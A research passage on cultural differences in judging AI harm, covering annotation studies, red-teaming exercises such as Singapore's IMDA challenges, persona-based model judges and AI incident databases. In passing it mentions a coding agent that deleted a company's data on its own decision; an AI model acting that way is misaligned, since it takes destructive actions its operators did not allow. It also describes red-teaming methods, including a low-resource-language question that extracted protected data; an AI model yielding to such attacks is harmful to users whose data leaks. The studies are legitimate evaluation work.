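The ecological fallacy is inferring one person's view from the average of their group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, give the example of white raters, who may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic. This does not mean that any particular white rater will.

The researchers tested how much group membership helps to predict individual judgments, using 111,780 ratings of online comments from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model learned from each person's previous ratings. A second model also learned patterns shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third model was like the second, but with the raters shuffled between groups so that the groups no longer reflected these traits.

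The model with real groups did not perform significantly better than the basic model or the one with shuffled groups. For women's ratings, the basic model scored 62.2 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, the model with real gender groups 62.3 and the one with shuffled groups 62.4. This does not prove that gender is irrelevant, because the basic model had already seen how each woman rated other comments. Orlikowski and colleagues note that group membership can still help in making a first guess about someone whose ratings are unknown, as is usually the case when developers recruit raters.

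A small explained share and an important difference between groups can coexist. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B consider a comment offensive. A majority vote would label it offensive in A and acceptable in B. Yet if a researcher pools equal numbers of raters from each country, country explains only 4% of the variation:

- the average across both countries is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
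- each country's average is 10 points from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01
- the share explained by country is 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 4%

A person's country would also be a poor predictor of whether they would object. If we paired a random person from A with a random person from B, the two would agree in 48% of pairs. Only the person from A would object in 36% of pairs, and only the person from B would object in 16%.

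Wang and colleagues use this point to explain why studies of demographics seem to conflict. They divide each rating into three parts:

rating = general view of the comment + group's deviation from that view + individual's own deviation

Averaging many raters tends to cancel out their individual deviations. If these deviations have variance σ², their average over *n* raters has variance σ²/*n*, while the group's deviation stays the same size. Background may therefore seem hardly to matter in a study that tries to predict individuals' ratings, yet show a clear effect in one that compares large groups.

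For the imaginary comment, σ² is 0.24 within each country. The average of four raters from a country would typically miss the country's true figure by about 24 percentage points, far more than the 10 points by which each country differs from the overall average. With 100 raters, the typical error falls to about 5 points. D3CODE has roughly 32 ratings per comment, or about four per region. That is usually too few to establish that a region differs on a particular comment, but the dataset is large enough to show regional patterns across many comments.

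Wang and colleagues' experiments offer weaker support for their explanation. Giving language models information about raters' backgrounds hardly improved predictions of individual labels, but reduced the error in predicting the average of all raters by about 30%. However, a model without this information receives the same text each time and should give the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, so its predicted average will be 0 or 1. Any information that made its answers vary could bring that prediction closer to the actual average, whether or not the model captured how the groups differ.

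### Recruiting raters for the comment

The evidence favours using country to decide where to recruit raters, but not to predict an individual rater's views. Saakyan and colleagues recommend balancing rater pools by cultural values as well as age, gender and ethnicity. Where nobody has measured raters' values, they suggest using the country where each rater was born or has lived longest. They prefer these to nationality because people with several nationalities may report whichever one a platform pays best.

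Maurer and colleagues recommend spending more of the budget on comments likely to divide raters. A project could ask many women from different backgrounds about a slur aimed at women, and use fewer raters for comments that nearly everyone judges alike. This fits the finding that raters' traits matter mainly in combination with the content. But developers would have to predict which comments will be divisive, and they may miss topics that are sensitive only in countries they know little about.

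Online recruitment limits what any of these designs can show about a country. People who join survey panels and can rate comments in English are likely to be younger, more urban and better educated than others in their country, especially where few people speak English. Recruiting more of them would make estimates of their views more precise but would not make the sample more representative.

D3CODE's results may not carry over to AI systems either. Readers can judge a social media comment partly by what they think its writer meant, but a chatbot's reply has no human writer. PluriHarms is closer to AI safety work, but its participants rated people's requests rather than a chatbot's replies.

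Like DICES, neither dataset records whom raters blamed. This can't be inferred from the moral questionnaire, because someone who cares deeply about protecting others might blame either the writer of an insult or the website that published it.

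## A red-teaming exercise with nine Asian countries

The raters in DICES and D3CODE judged material that other people had collected, whereas red-teamers help decide what such material contains. In late 2024, a Singapore government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), invited people from nine Asian countries to choose which cultural biases mattered most to them and then look for those biases in AI models.

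IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two rounds of testing. In November, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies met in Singapore. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online. The agency ran both rounds with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

The participants tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages. Each country's team tested three of the four models, which were given code names, in English and in a regional language such as Hindi, Thai or Malay. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the exercise is now more useful as evidence about testing than about current chatbots.

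### Nine lists of concerns

The organisers held two online workshops before the November event. They started from a list of nine types of bias, adapted from BBQ, a benchmark of social biases relevant to English speakers in the United States. Participants gave examples from their own countries and languages, then voted for the types that concerned them most. The table gives each team's top three in order of priority.

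| Country | Top concerns |
|---|---|
| China | National identity, geography, gender |
| India | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | Socio-economic status, geography, religion |
| Japan | Gender, socio-economic status, race or ethnicity |
| Malaysia | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Singapore | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| South Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
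| Thailand | National identity, socio-economic status, geography |
| Vietnam | Geography, gender, age |

BBQ has no category for caste or for regions within a country. The organisers added geography to their list before the vote, and five of the nine teams chose it. Caste was not on the list, but the Indian team made it their first priority. Testers who worked only from BBQ's American categories could easily have missed both.

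Regional stereotypes are also hard for outsiders to recognise. Chinese participants described a belief that people from Shanghai are cunning, and Vietnamese participants described northerners' reputation for stinginess. In South Korea, people expect southwesterners to be politically progressive and southeasterners to be conservative. A rater who doesn't know these reputations may see nothing wrong with a reply that repeats one.

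Two countries can also use the same category for different problems. The Vietnamese team chose age because people in Vietnam tend to respect the old and may look down on the young, whereas Western discussions of ageism usually concern prejudice against older people. Physical appearance is a less convincing example of a local concern. IMDA calls it unique to South Korea, but BBQ includes it, and the organisers had left it off their own list.

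No team put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, although Indonesian participants described prejudice against gay and transgender people. In the challenge, testers could raise these subjects only in an open category for other biases. A few experts voting on priorities can therefore overlook a minority in their own country, much as an American list omits caste.

The teams averaged six people each. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), the Japanese participants came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, the Japan AI Safety Institute and the Japan Deep Learning Association. People from these institutions may be good at spotting bias in a chatbot's reply, but their priorities may not match those of the Japanese public. IMDA acknowledges that such small groups may not represent the diversity within each country.

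### What the testers found

The organisers told testers to behave like ordinary users with no hostile intent. When a model gave a biased reply, the tester flagged it and wrote a reason, and an annotator decided whether to accept the report. An accepted report earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two, one point if it took three, and none if it took more.

Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 reports from the in-person event (60.4%) and 1,887 of the 3,104 from the online round (60.8%). In every country, the replies in accepted reports linked caring for others with women, and they tended to describe people from capital cities or richer regions favorably. Testers often got biased replies by asking about something positive, such as which group was the richest or best-looking. One model wrote a scene about three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese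 name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name.

In the in-person event, 86.1% of the successful reports used a single prompt. This suggests bias was easy to find, but the scoring system also gave testers a strong reason to stop after one prompt.

The next table shows how many of the in-person reports annotators accepted for each type of bias.

| Type of bias | English | Regional languages |
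|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 of 218 (47.2%) | 245 of 352 (69.6%) |
| Geography or national identity | 88 of 180 (48.9%) | 214 of 330 (64.8%) |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 115 of 207 (55.6%) | 190 of 298 (63.8%) |
| Socio-economic status | 67 of 145 (46.2%) | 186 of 281 (66.2%) |
| Caste, appearance, age and others | 35 of 79 (44.3%) | 92 of 119 (77.3%) |
| All | 408 of 829 (49.2%) | 927 of 1,380 (67.2%) |

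Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted reports, which IMDA treats as a sign that the models' safeguards may be weaker outside English. That figure exaggerates the difference, because testers submitted 62.5% of all reports in those languages. If annotators had accepted English and regional reports at the same rate, the regional share would still have been 62.5%. The acceptance rates, 67.2% for regional-language reports and 49.2% for English ones, are a better comparison.

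Even this gap may come from the annotators or testers rather than the models. Staff affiliated with the agency graded the English replies, while an annotator appointed for each country graded those in its regional language. The regional annotators may have been less strict, or better at recognising local prejudice. IMDA notes that testers may have written more effective prompts in the language they knew best. They could also reuse prompts from the English challenge.

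The gap was widest for caste, appearance, age and other local concerns, at 33 percentage points, and narrowest for race, religion and ethnicity, at eight. Perhaps the models' safeguards were weakest against local prejudices in local languages, or perhaps annotators in India, South Korea and Vietnam recognised prejudices that the agency's staff missed in English. The organisers could have distinguished these explanations by having the same bilingual annotators grade both sets. The local-concerns category is also small, so a few productive testers could have strongly affected its results.

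These percentages give the share of flagged replies that annotators accepted. They leave out replies that testers thought were fine, so they do not measure how often the models produced biased replies. A tester who flagged one reply in a hundred conversations, and had it accepted, would have a success rate of 100%. IMDA concludes that cultural bias is "not uncommon in everyday use", but the testers earned points for finding it, and their instructions included advice on getting round the models' checks. Ordinary users might see much less of it.

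The choice of what to test also shaped the results. Gender bias made up 26.1% of accepted reports, more than any other type, and IMDA suggests that such figures could help developers decide which safeguards to strengthen. But testers also submitted more reports about gender than about any other type of bias (25.8%), and annotators accepted reports at a similar rate for every type, from 59% to 64%.

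### Who decided what was harmful

The teams chose the topics of the test but had less control over the threshold for harm. IMDA recommends a guide that defines what counts as harmful, written in consultation with people from the country concerned. Its published annotators' guide contains no such definition. It explains how to award points, briefly describes each type of bias, and gives three rules. The conversation had to be one that could happen naturally, the prompt had to reflect a non-Western setting, and the tester could use no more than three prompts.

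Annotators learned more at a half-day training session, where the organisers discussed difficult cases between fact and prejudice. After that, they relied largely on their own judgement. If anyone disputed a score, the agency and Humane Intelligence made the final decision. The threshold therefore depended partly on the organisers and partly on who was grading.

This matters most for the regional languages, because each country had one appointed annotator grading its reports at the in-person event. IMDA reports that acceptance rates varied significantly between countries and languages, and says that more annotators would have helped. A high rate could mean that a model was worse in that language, that the testers were more skilful or that the country's one annotator was lenient. The split votes in DICES suggest that we can learn little about a country from one person's verdict on a borderline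 reply.

Annotators rejected about four in ten reports. Some rejections probably meant that the annotator considered the flagged reply acceptable, while others may have meant that the prompt was too manipulative or did not reflect the local culture. The published totals do not separate these reasons, so the rejection rate cannot be read as the share of flagged replies that were harmless. The totals do show that testers and annotators often disagreed even when they represented the same country, since the regional annotators rejected 449 of 1,380 reports, or about a third.

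Annotators had to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and marked only 17 of the 2,209 in-person reports as disputed. Several found the choice difficult, and some wondered whether a sliding scale would have worked better. One borderline reply suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. The tester objected that the reply ignored other regions. IMDA thinks it may be unfair to penalise the model, because many people in India look for a partner with a similar background.

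It is harder to judge whether a reply endorses a prejudice or only describes it. In one successful report from Vietnam, a model explained why a company director might think a woman unsuited to management, citing a shortage of female role models and people's prejudices about family duties. The tester wrote that the reply assumed women were unsuited to leadership and justified this view. Another reader might think the reply explained sexism without approving of it.

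The organisers call their findings "indicative signals" and list several other limitations. Testers asked each model different questions, so the results cannot be used to rank the models. The models' command of the regional languages was uneven, and they sometimes answered in the wrong language. Some questions forced a model to choose between two groups, and it may have picked whichever came first. The organisers could check this by reversing the order.

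Singapore's next exercise tested for data leaks, which avoided the problem of defining harm. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. A tester succeeded by obtaining a hidden code, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was offensive.

The new format also makes comparisons between languages easier to interpret. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract data from an app in English, but got it immediately by asking a simple question in Khmer, Cambodia's main language. Annotator leniency cannot explain that difference. But this is only one example. The method also works only for failures with a clear right answer, which excludes most of the cultural biases that the teams had voted for in 2024.

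### American testers and company rules

Some earlier red-teaming projects drew on a much narrower group of people. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a project at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 online workers, all based in the United States. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white and none was under 25. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects what that small group thought to try.

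The team deliberately left "harmful" undefined. At each turn, the tester picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated how successful the whole attack had been. The researchers used the choices between replies to train a model that scored how harmless a reply was, and used those scores to make their chatbots safer, so the testers' personal views of harm became part of the safety training. When other reviewers rated a sample of the attacks, their agreement on what counted as a success was only poor to fair.

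Weidinger and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in STAR, a 2024 Google DeepMind project. They gave testers named rules and usually matched annotators to the targeted group. They also gave some conversations about ethnic and gender groups to annotators outside the targeted group, which let them measure the effect of matching. The table shows how often each set of annotators decided that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

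| Rule | Members of the targeted group | Other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Discriminatory stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

The gap for hate speech is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap for stereotypes could be. The researchers read a sample of the explanations and concluded that the two sets of annotators also noticed different things. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Other annotators seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. In Singapore, positively slanted questions often produced bias, so annotators from outside the group might miss much of the bias that such testing finds.

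Matching testers to the targeted group made no clear difference. Testers who attacked the chatbot with stereotypes about their own group got it to break the intended rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders. STAR therefore supports choosing annotators from the affected group more strongly than choosing testers from it. The result may not apply to prejudices few outsiders know about, such as those based on caste or region, because the project covered only broad American categories of race and gender.

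All of STAR's participants lived in the United States, and the rules came from the company's safety policy, which it did not publish in detail. Members of a targeted group could judge whether a reply broke a rule, but the company had already decided what the rules covered. In Singapore, the teams had more influence over the topics, though not much more over the definition of harm.

### The cost to members of stereotyped groups

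Asking people to look for prejudice against themselves can hurt them. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and employers sometimes treat their graduates as less able. The stereotype combines education with geography, one of the South Korean team's main concerns in Singapore.

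Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot produce stereotypes about people like them. Together they made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful. They answered psychological questionnaires before and after the task.

| Measure | Change after the task | Size of the change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
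| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No reliable change | – |

Distress and negative emotions rose sharply. Participants' opinion of themselves was less affected than their sense of how their group was regarded, although a small fall in self-esteem could easily go undetected in a study of 20 people. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the distress came from seeing prejudice against one's own group and how much from 45 minutes of offensive text. They also did not follow participants over time. They had screened out seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma, so the effects might be worse in an unscreened workforce.

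Participants also found the work rewarding. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time, and many believed their experience helped them find subtle bias and protect others like them. Some felt proud and hurt at once, because success meant getting the chatbot to insult them. The Singapore challenge, like most red-teaming, awarded points only for bad replies. Kim and colleagues suggest that projects also reward testers for recording good ones.

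Some participants heard the chatbot's replies as society's opinion. One said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from so many people's writing. This resembles a collective attribution, since it traces the insult to a prejudiced public. The researchers did not ask whom participants blamed. Someone who hears a reply as society's opinion might blame the developer less for it, or might blame the developer more for repeating the prejudice to millions of users.

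Participants' harm ratings, like the Vietnamese case, raised the question of whether describing discrimination amounts to endorsing it. Participants often considered a reply harmful when it presented discrimination as a fact of life and advised them to overcome it by their own efforts. Some of STAR's annotators were more lenient about stories that depicted prejudice, arguing that a chatbot could describe it without promoting it. A developer who wants consistent labels needs a rule for such cases, and that rule will favor one of these views over the other.

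### How instructions assign responsibility

The instructions for a red-teaming exercise also affect who appears to be at fault when a model fails. In Singapore, testers played ordinary users, and annotators were to award points only for conversations that could happen naturally. If a model insulted people from a poor region after an innocent question, the user had done nothing wrong, so the failure counted against the model. A report was supposed to receive no points if the tester had tricked the model into the same insult.

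The path model of blame would predict this difference. An ordinary user means no harm, so blame would tend to fall on the developer, who can expect ordinary questions and prepare for them. In an adversarial test, the user is a more obvious culprit because they caused the harm on purpose. The developer may still have had a duty to make the system resistant to attack, but it now shares the blame with the user.

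This argument is theoretical and none of these exercises tested it, but there are some signs that annotators think this way. Weidinger and colleagues told their annotators to judge only whether the chatbot had broken the rule and to ignore whether the user had. Some still argued that the attacker was to blame for forcing or tricking the chatbot into a bad reply. In the Korean study, participants were sometimes unsure how to rate a harmful reply if their own prompt had asked for the stereotype too directly. In both cases, a judgment about responsibility seems to have affected a harm label.

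If annotators excuse replies that the user provoked, a failure rate from adversarial testing may understate how much harmful text a model produced. Testing with ordinary questions avoids this problem but provides less evidence of how the model would handle a determined attacker. Singapore's 2026 exercise let testers use pressure and deception, such as pretending to own the app, and counted every hidden code they obtained. Annotators could not excuse the app under this scoring, though the public might still blame a data thief more than the company whose app leaked the data.

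STAR's design allows a partial test of the argument, because the researchers randomly assigned testers to be more or less aggressive. But aggressive testers probably get worse replies, which would affect the ratings regardless of what annotators thought of the user. A cleaner experiment would show all annotators the same conversation, but tell some that the user is a curious student and others that the user is a paid attacker. Annotators would rate the harm in the reply separately from the blame that the user, the chatbot and the developer deserve.

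Running this experiment in several countries could also show whether culture affects how far people excuse a manipulated model. Observers who give more weight to circumstances might treat the attacker's pressure as an excuse for the chatbot, as Chinese participants in one study did for an employee who committed fraud at a supervisor's request. Observers who care mainly about outcomes might give the reply the same label no matter who asked for it.

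## Language models standing in for raters from different cultures

The 2024 Singapore challenge needed more than 350 people to produce about 5,300 reports of bias. By contrast, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *CuRSE-Bench*, collected 93,499 harm scores in about three hours by having one language model play seven judges, six of them experts on different parts of the world. This is persona prompting, or instructing a language model to judge as a member of a stated group would. Cost is the main attraction, and it also led Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ExCAM*, to train a model that flags cultural errors.

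### Six simulated anthropologists

The instructions for a model judge usually specify whose point of view to take, what to look for and what scale to use. Researchers can then compare its scores with people's and check whether rewording the instructions changes its scores.

Jang and colleagues wanted to know whether an ordinary model judge misses harms that are obvious only in some cultures. They built 10,709 image-generation prompts that look innocent to most people but carry an offensive meaning in one region. One describes a man in a bright green cap posing beside his wife and her colleague. In China, a green hat is an insult implying that a man's wife is unfaithful. They also included 2,648 control prompts describing harms that anyone would recognise, such as a gunman threatening a shop clerk.

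For each prompt, a model first listed the people, objects, action, clothing and setting. A judge then read this list, not a picture, and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly the scene fitted a named type of harm, such as mockery or religious offence. Six judges played fictional anthropologists, each with a short briefing on one region's history, taboos and coded references. The seventh, "culture-blind" judge was told it had no particular cultural background.

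The table shows the average scores for the prompts with a hidden regional meaning.

| Region where the scene is offensive | Other five personas | That region's persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 6.17 | 7.52 | 1.35 |
| East Asia | 5.99 | 7.31 | 1.32 |
| Middle East | 6.46 | 7.17 | 0.71 |
| Europe | 7.30 | 7.93 | 0.63 |
| South America | 7.54 | 8.17 | 0.62 |
| South Asia | 7.52 | 8.10 | 0.58 |

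Each persona rated its own region's harms higher than the other personas did. The matching persona also scored these prompts higher than the culture-blind judge did (7.74 against 6.92), but the two scored the controls almost identically, so the regional personas were not simply harsher. The gap between persona and judge was about the same for Western regions (0.85) as for Asia and the Middle East (0.87) and therefore does not follow an East–West divide.

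All these scores came from a single model, Qwen3.5-27B, which rated East Asian scenes as more offensive when it had a briefing on East Asia. The scores don't measure how offensive people in East Asia find those scenes. The briefings also contained some of the answers. The European one, for example, named neo-Nazi number codes that appeared in the prompts. When the researchers removed every prompt that shared a code or theme with its region's briefing, about a third of the total, the gap with the culture-blind judge fell from 0.82 to 0.63 overall, and from 0.55 to 0.25 for Europe.

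Jang and colleagues also tested whether the facts in the briefing mattered, or only the role of an expert looking for hidden meanings. When they gave the East Asian persona the European briefing, its average score for East Asian scenes was 7.16, compared with 7.67 with the right briefing and 7.45 with none. The facts mattered, since the wrong ones made the judge worse. But the right briefing raised the score by only 0.22 points over no briefing, while the East Asian gap in the main experiment was 0.95. The researchers describe the three sets of instructions as identical apart from the briefing, so much of the larger gap may have come from the expert role.

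Small changes in wording could remove the effect. In a pilot with 120 prompts, Jang and colleagues told every judge to consider coded and cultural meanings, and told the personas not to inflate their scores. The personas then scored the culture-specific prompts slightly lower than the culture-blind judge did. Without those two instructions, the personas scored them 0.59 points higher than that judge. The researchers left both instructions out of the main experiment because the hint about coded and cultural meanings helped the culture-blind judge. Developers might therefore catch some of the same harms without a persona by telling an ordinary judge to look for coded meanings.

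Two student researchers for each region, at least one of them a native speaker of a local language, reviewed every proposed symbol or practice. Twenty-six unpaid volunteers from the regions then reviewed the finished prompts, and the team dropped any that the volunteers did not confirm as harmful. Some regions had very few volunteers. South America had two, one from Brazil and one from Argentina.

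This is good evidence that the scenes can offend someone in the region, but it does not validate the personas' scores. The researchers report no human ratings on the 0–10 scale, so we can't tell whether a persona's 8 matches local opinion or exaggerates it. Every culture-specific prompt had also passed a test for harmfulness, so a judge that gave high scores to everything would have agreed with the volunteers every time.

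### Model judges and two groups of people

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that CuRSE-Bench lacks, though for taste rather than harm. Five American and five Chinese annotators looked at 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture and answered a question about each on a scale from 1 to 5. All ten were aged 24 to 30 and knew both cultures well. The team chose subjects on which the two cultures might differ, such as convenience-store food, which many Americans consider poor quality but many people in China consider fresh and reliable.

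Annotators agreed well within each group but hardly at all between groups. The American and Chinese averages for an image differed by 1.77 points, and each group tended to like an image slightly less when the other group liked it more. A model therefore could not agree closely with both groups. Six models, three American and three Chinese, rated the same images in English and Chinese, with and without instructions to answer as an American or a Chinese person. The table shows the average difference between the models' ratings and each group's.

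| Images | Distance from American ratings | Distance from Chinese ratings |
|---|---|---|
| American subjects | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese subjects | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The models' ratings were slightly closer to the American annotators' on American subjects and much closer to the Chinese annotators' on Chinese subjects. American models showed the same pattern, so a model's country of origin made little difference.

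Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to two failures. In a calibration failure, a judge does not use the scale as people do. These models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and even for the 213 images that the Americans rated 2 or lower, they did so only 10% to 24% of the time. In an orientation failure, a judge falls back on one culture's standards even when told to apply another's. When the researchers told the models to answer as Americans, five of the six still rated Chinese subjects more like the Chinese annotators did.

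In this experiment, the models' reluctance to give low scores is hard to separate from their lean toward the Chinese annotators. The Chinese annotators gave higher scores than the Americans on many of the disputed images, so a judge that avoids low scores will tend to agree with them whatever its cultural leanings. The American persona barely reduced this reluctance, which could also explain much of the lean that remained. Lee and colleagues believe that something more is involved. A set of images that the Americans consistently scored higher would be a better test.

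Giving the models real examples did not help either. The team showed them five images with one group's ratings, one image for each point on the scale. The models then gave more 5s but did not give more low scores. Their ratings also moved further from Americans' ratings of Chinese subjects, even when the examples came from Americans.

These results may not apply to harm labels. A model that rarely criticises a meal might also rarely call a picture offensive, but in the audit of ableist comments, American models were harsher than disabled people in either country. Developers should compare a judge with each group separately, because a single figure for "agreement with humans" would have hidden that the models agreed more with one group.

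### Local raters in six places

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) relied much more on local people. Teams in Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote prompts based on their own laws and customs. Each prompt combined a short question with an image. Native speakers then translated them, giving 6,448 prompts in eight languages. In one, a user asks "Should I gift this?" about a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral", so a reply encouraging the gift would be safe but culturally inappropriate. Three local annotators gave each reply in a sample separate ratings for safety and appropriateness.

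The team also gave some of the prompts to three leading commercial models and identified three common types of failure:

- *Misidentifying the image.* All three models mistook camphor cubes, which are poisonous, for sugar when a user asked in Tamil whether to eat them.
- *Missing the local meaning.* When a user in Taiwan asked "Should I call a person like this?" about a picture of a bus, one model suggested "bus driver".
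- *Refusing badly.* Asked about a Korean chat message proposing a paid meeting, one model said that the answer depended on what the user wanted, while the other two warned of grooming.

A persona would not necessarily prevent the first type, because a judge can know a region's customs and still misread a picture.

Using local raters does not guarantee a representative sample. Three volunteers rated the replies for Bangladesh, a country of more than 170 million people. The team collected no demographic data about them, explaining that it was irrelevant to the research and could have identified members of such a small group. Without that data, readers cannot check whether all three shared a religion, class or home region.

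High agreement among three people is weak evidence of a national consensus. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the raters in Bangladesh and Singapore scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while those in India, Pakistan and Taiwan scored between 0.35 and 0.65. The Bangladeshi replies may have been easier to judge, or the three volunteers may have had similar backgrounds or learned to apply the guidelines in the same way.

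The team did record how other groups of raters were narrow. All eight raters for Hindi and Tamil in India were Hindu. The nine who rated Korean-language replies co-authored the study, and eight were graduate students. The Singaporean raters worked in Malay and Tamil, and the team acknowledges that it left out Chinese Singaporeans, the country's largest ethnic group.

Parrish and colleagues still needed models to rate replies on a large scale. They built a judge from several models, with one breaking ties, and improved its instructions using examples where it disagreed with people. But the judge missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people had found in the systems that seldom broke the rules. The researchers recommend using it for sorting and analysis, not to replace people.

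An overall accuracy figure could hide this weakness. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and a judge misses 33 of them but raises no false alarms. It would judge 967 replies correctly, an accuracy of 96.7%, while catching only 17 of the 50 unsafe ones.

### Three people or thousands of simulated ratings

A small group of real raters can miss the local average by chance, while a large number of simulated raters can miss it because they share a bias. Suppose local people's scores for an image have a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale. The average of three randomly chosen people would typically miss the true local average by about 1.2 points (2 ÷ √3). A persona that always scores one point too high would miss by one point, however many times a researcher ran it.

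In this example the persona is slightly more accurate than the three people, but a researcher would have to ask more people to find that out. The 93,499 scores in CuRSE-Bench cover many scenes but few points of view, because each persona gave one score per scene, with the model set to minimise randomness. Real people in a region disagree, so treating the persona's score as any one person's opinion would commit the ecological fallacy.

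Real raters are most useful for measuring a persona's error. If 900 randomly sampled local people each rated one scene, a researcher could estimate the average gap between the persona and the public to within about 0.07 points (2 ÷ √900). Their ratings would not be enough to determine the score for any particular scene. Three volunteers rating 300 scenes each could not replace them, because the volunteers' personal leanings would affect every score.

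For now, personas are better suited to flagging scenes that may offend than to deciding whether they do. A false alarm takes up a little of a local reviewer's time, but if a persona wrongly approves an image, a person may never see it. Developers should therefore also send local reviewers a random sample of the images that personas approve.

### Whether models blame people, situations or groups

If models replaced people in assigning responsibility, the way the models explain events would matter too. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reported that GPT's answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese than in English. The language of an incident report might therefore change whom a model identifies as responsible.

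Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, tested the idea with eight models and 30 stories about people's behaviour. They found no overall difference between English and Chinese in how strongly the models preferred dispositional to situational explanations. But three models did respond to the language, including GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE, the two that the original study had tested. Sun and Wang also instructed the models to answer as an "average Chinese person", which could have hidden an effect of language by giving them the same point of view in both languages.

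Only one of these tests compared a person with a group. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, adapted the story by Menon's team about a badly adjusted employee. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 rated ten possible reasons why a worker kept arriving late, 100 times each in both languages.

| Type of explanation | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 4.74 | 4.68 |
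| Collective | 2.93 | 3.05 |

Both differences are in the same direction as the one Menon's team found between Americans and people in Hong Kong, but they are tiny. A difference can be consistent across 100 runs of a model and still be too small to matter. In both languages, the models favoured individual explanations by a wide margin. Other tasks in the same study gave the opposite pattern, with more attention to context in English than in Chinese.

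The identity of the person in the story may also matter. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that models tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to luck or a difficult task. These attributions varied with the person's gender, race, religion and nationality, and the clearest differences were between men and women. A model could therefore assign two people different degrees of responsibility for the same mistake, whatever culture it was imitating.

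These experiments measured explanation rather than blame, and none involved an AI failure. They do not show whether a model playing a Japanese rater would blame a company's new chief executive more than a model playing an American rater would. Researchers could start with the school lunch story, because Zemba and colleagues published ratings of it from real students in both countries. They would need to change the story's details, since a model may have learned the original results from its training data.

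## Who is named responsible in AI incident records

DICES, D3CODE and most datasets like them label harm but not who is responsible for it. Public records of AI failures also name the companies and people involved, which makes them the closest thing researchers have to a large set of responsibility labels. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, is one of the main collections. Anyone can nominate a published report, and the database's editors group reports into incidents and write a short description of each.

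### What the fields record

According to the AI Incident Database's guide for editors, the developer is whoever built, trained or supplied the AI system, and the deployer is whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used it in that event. Another field lists the people or things harmed, usually as a group, with individual names only where they are useful. The website labels the whole statement "alleged".

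These fields record who was involved, not who was to blame. A company can build a sound system that someone else misuses, and an important party may fit none of the fields. For example, Railway's interface let a single command erase PocketOS's data, but Railway neither built nor used the coding agent, so an editor following the definitions would have no obvious field for Railway. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses ambiguities that the database's editors have met while indexing more than 750 incidents.

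Descriptions can assign responsibility too, as the OECD's incident monitor did when it attributed the PocketOS deletion to the agent's "autonomous decision".

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) came closer to recording responsibility. Its first set of categories, described in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, had a field for up to three parties "responsible" for the AI system, defined as those with operational control over the system or over the people who controlled it. In about 100 incidents, annotators most often entered Google (19), Amazon (7), Tesla (5), Facebook (4) and Apple (4), all American companies. Control is one factor people consider when assigning blame, but a company can control a system without having been able to foresee the harm.

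Annotators also labelled intent, classing 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and four as deliberate or expected. Studies in Fiji and elsewhere suggest that people from different societies disagree most about accidental harm. If so, their responsibility labels would differ most on the kind of incident that makes up most of this set, though nobody has tested this.

CSET's later framework, *Adding structure to AI Harm*, does not include a culprit in its definition of AI harm. The definition has four elements: an entity that experiences the harm, a harmful event or the risk of one, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The link exists if the harm would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently.

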